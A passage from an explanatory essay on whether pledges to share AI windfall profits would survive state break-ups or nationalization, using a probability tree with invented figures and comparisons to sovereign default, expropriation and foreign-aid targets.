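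If rates rise with income, however, a break-up can shrink the payment. Under the Windfall Clause's rates, and with the same world output of $268 trillion, the federation would have owed $488 billion. Each successor's $2.5 trillion is below 1 per cent of world output, so each owes only 1 per cent of what it earns above $268 billion, which is about $22 billion, or $45 billion for the two. The break-up cuts the payment by 91 per cent although nobody has become poorer or broken a promise. O'Keefe and colleagues would stop a company from exploiting this by counting its subsidiaries' profits together. A treaty would need to do the same for successor states.

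Advanced AI is also unusual as property because each successor can keep a complete copy of a trained model, whereas a dam stays in one successor's territory. The data centres and power stations that run the model cannot be copied, so the successor with most of them may earn nearly all the income. If the treaty fixed a sum instead of a percentage, the other successor could owe part of that sum despite earning little of the income.

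New states have more reason to accept inherited promises than secure governments do to keep their own. They want recognition, seats in international organizations and access to loans, and other governments can ask them to sign an agreement in return. The United States obtained the Lisbon Protocol, which dealt with Soviet nuclear missiles, within five months of the Soviet Union's end. This leverage fades once the new states have been recognized. It also belongs mainly to powerful states, so poorer countries would have to persuade them to ask new states to honor the AI sharing pledge too.

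### A probability tree

A forecaster can combine these judgements in a *probability tree*, which splits the future into separate branches. The forecaster multiplies the chance of each branch by the chance that the pledge survives in it, then adds the results. The example below uses invented inputs for a company's pledge. "Honoured" means that the beneficiaries receive at least half of what the formula requires over the first ten years of payments.

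| Branch | Chance of the branch | Chance the pledge is honoured | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No takeover | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| Takeover that leaves the company intact | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Takeover that moves the assets out | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.52 |

On these figures the pledge has a slightly better than even chance of surviving. If the three branches instead have chances of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the products are 0.14, 0.16 and 0.04, and the total falls to 0.34.

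The choice between those two sets of figures depends on how likely a takeover is if the company becomes extraordinarily rich, because the pledge pays only in that case. That is also when a state would most want to take the company over. Suppose the company has a 10 per cent chance of becoming that rich, and the state takes over in 80 per cent of those cases but in only about 36 per cent of the others. The overall chance of a takeover is 40 per cent, as in the table, but the beneficiaries should use 80 per cent, because in the other cases the company owes them nothing anyway. Someone who asks experts how likely nationalization is and puts their answer straight into the tree will probably be too optimistic.

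The figure of 0.7 for a company left alone may also be wrong. OpenAI replaced its profit cap without a takeover, and a company this rich could afford to fight a distributor in court for years. If the figure is 0.5, the first total drops from 0.52 to 0.40 and the second from 0.34 to 0.30. The no-takeover branch affects the first total more than either of the other branches, so the wording of the contract deserves as much attention as the politics.

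### Whether the new controller would want to pay

One reason to doubt that a pledge would survive is that the people promised the money may have nothing to withhold if it is broken, whereas lenders can refuse the next loan. A payment of $488 billion a year is also more than twice what rich countries gave in official aid in 2024, and any treasury could find other uses for it. Courts may be unable to enforce the pledge. O’Keefe and colleagues admit that a company with windfall profits would be one of the most powerful actors in the world, and might bribe or threaten the officials meant to hold it to its promise. A state that had absorbed such a company would be even harder to restrain.

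However, the payment may be small for whoever controls the wealth, because a tenth of one company's profit is a much smaller share of a country's output. If the country in the 2060 example produced $50 trillion a year, $488 billion would be about 1 per cent of its output. Under the earlier refusal condition, with logarithmic utility, a government gains only 0.01 by keeping 1 per cent, so even the insecure government described there, which valued good relations at 0.03, would pay.

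The public may also expect the government to share the gains. Daily Maverick argues that if a few shareholders take most of them, voters will ask why the public owns none of an industry built partly on research it paid for. It would be awkward for a government that had nationalized a developer in the public's name to ignore that question. But this pressure protects voters, and foreigners benefit only if those voters care about them or if their own governments have something to trade.

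The two arguments are less opposed than they look. If a rich government gains very little by refusing, a minor trade concession or some embarrassment at home may be enough to make it pay. Without any pressure, it may refuse to pay even a trivial sum. People drafting a pledge should therefore focus more on ensuring that somebody with a little influence will always object than on making refusal ruinous. A distributor with staff in many countries would help, as would a treaty whose members include the main chipmaking states.

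### Why debt rates do not carry over

Countries default in roughly 3 per cent of years, but this doesn't show that a pledge is safe, because the figure covers only governments that lenders had approved, and nobody screens a government before accepting its promise of a gift.

The timing also differs. Governments often default because they are short of money, whereas a windfall pledge falls due only when somebody has more money than ever before. Seizures of foreign firms may be a better guide, since they often came in good times. Even at their peak, between 1960 and 1976, governments in developing countries expropriated less than 5 per cent of the foreign-owned firms there. But most of those firms were ordinary businesses, and the world's most profitable AI developer would be a far more tempting target.

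Foreign aid is a closer comparison than either. In 1970 the UN General Assembly set rich countries a target of giving 0.7 per cent of their national income. Like many AI pledges, this was a promise of a percentage to people who could not sue. In 2024 only four of the main donor countries met the target, and the donors together gave about 0.33 per cent.

Britain went further than most countries by putting the target into law in 2015, but the act made ministers answerable to Parliament, not the courts. In 2021 the government cut aid to 0.5 per cent, under the same party that was in office when the act passed. In 2025 a government of the other main party announced a further cut, to 0.3 per cent by 2027. Britain missed no bond payments in any of those years.
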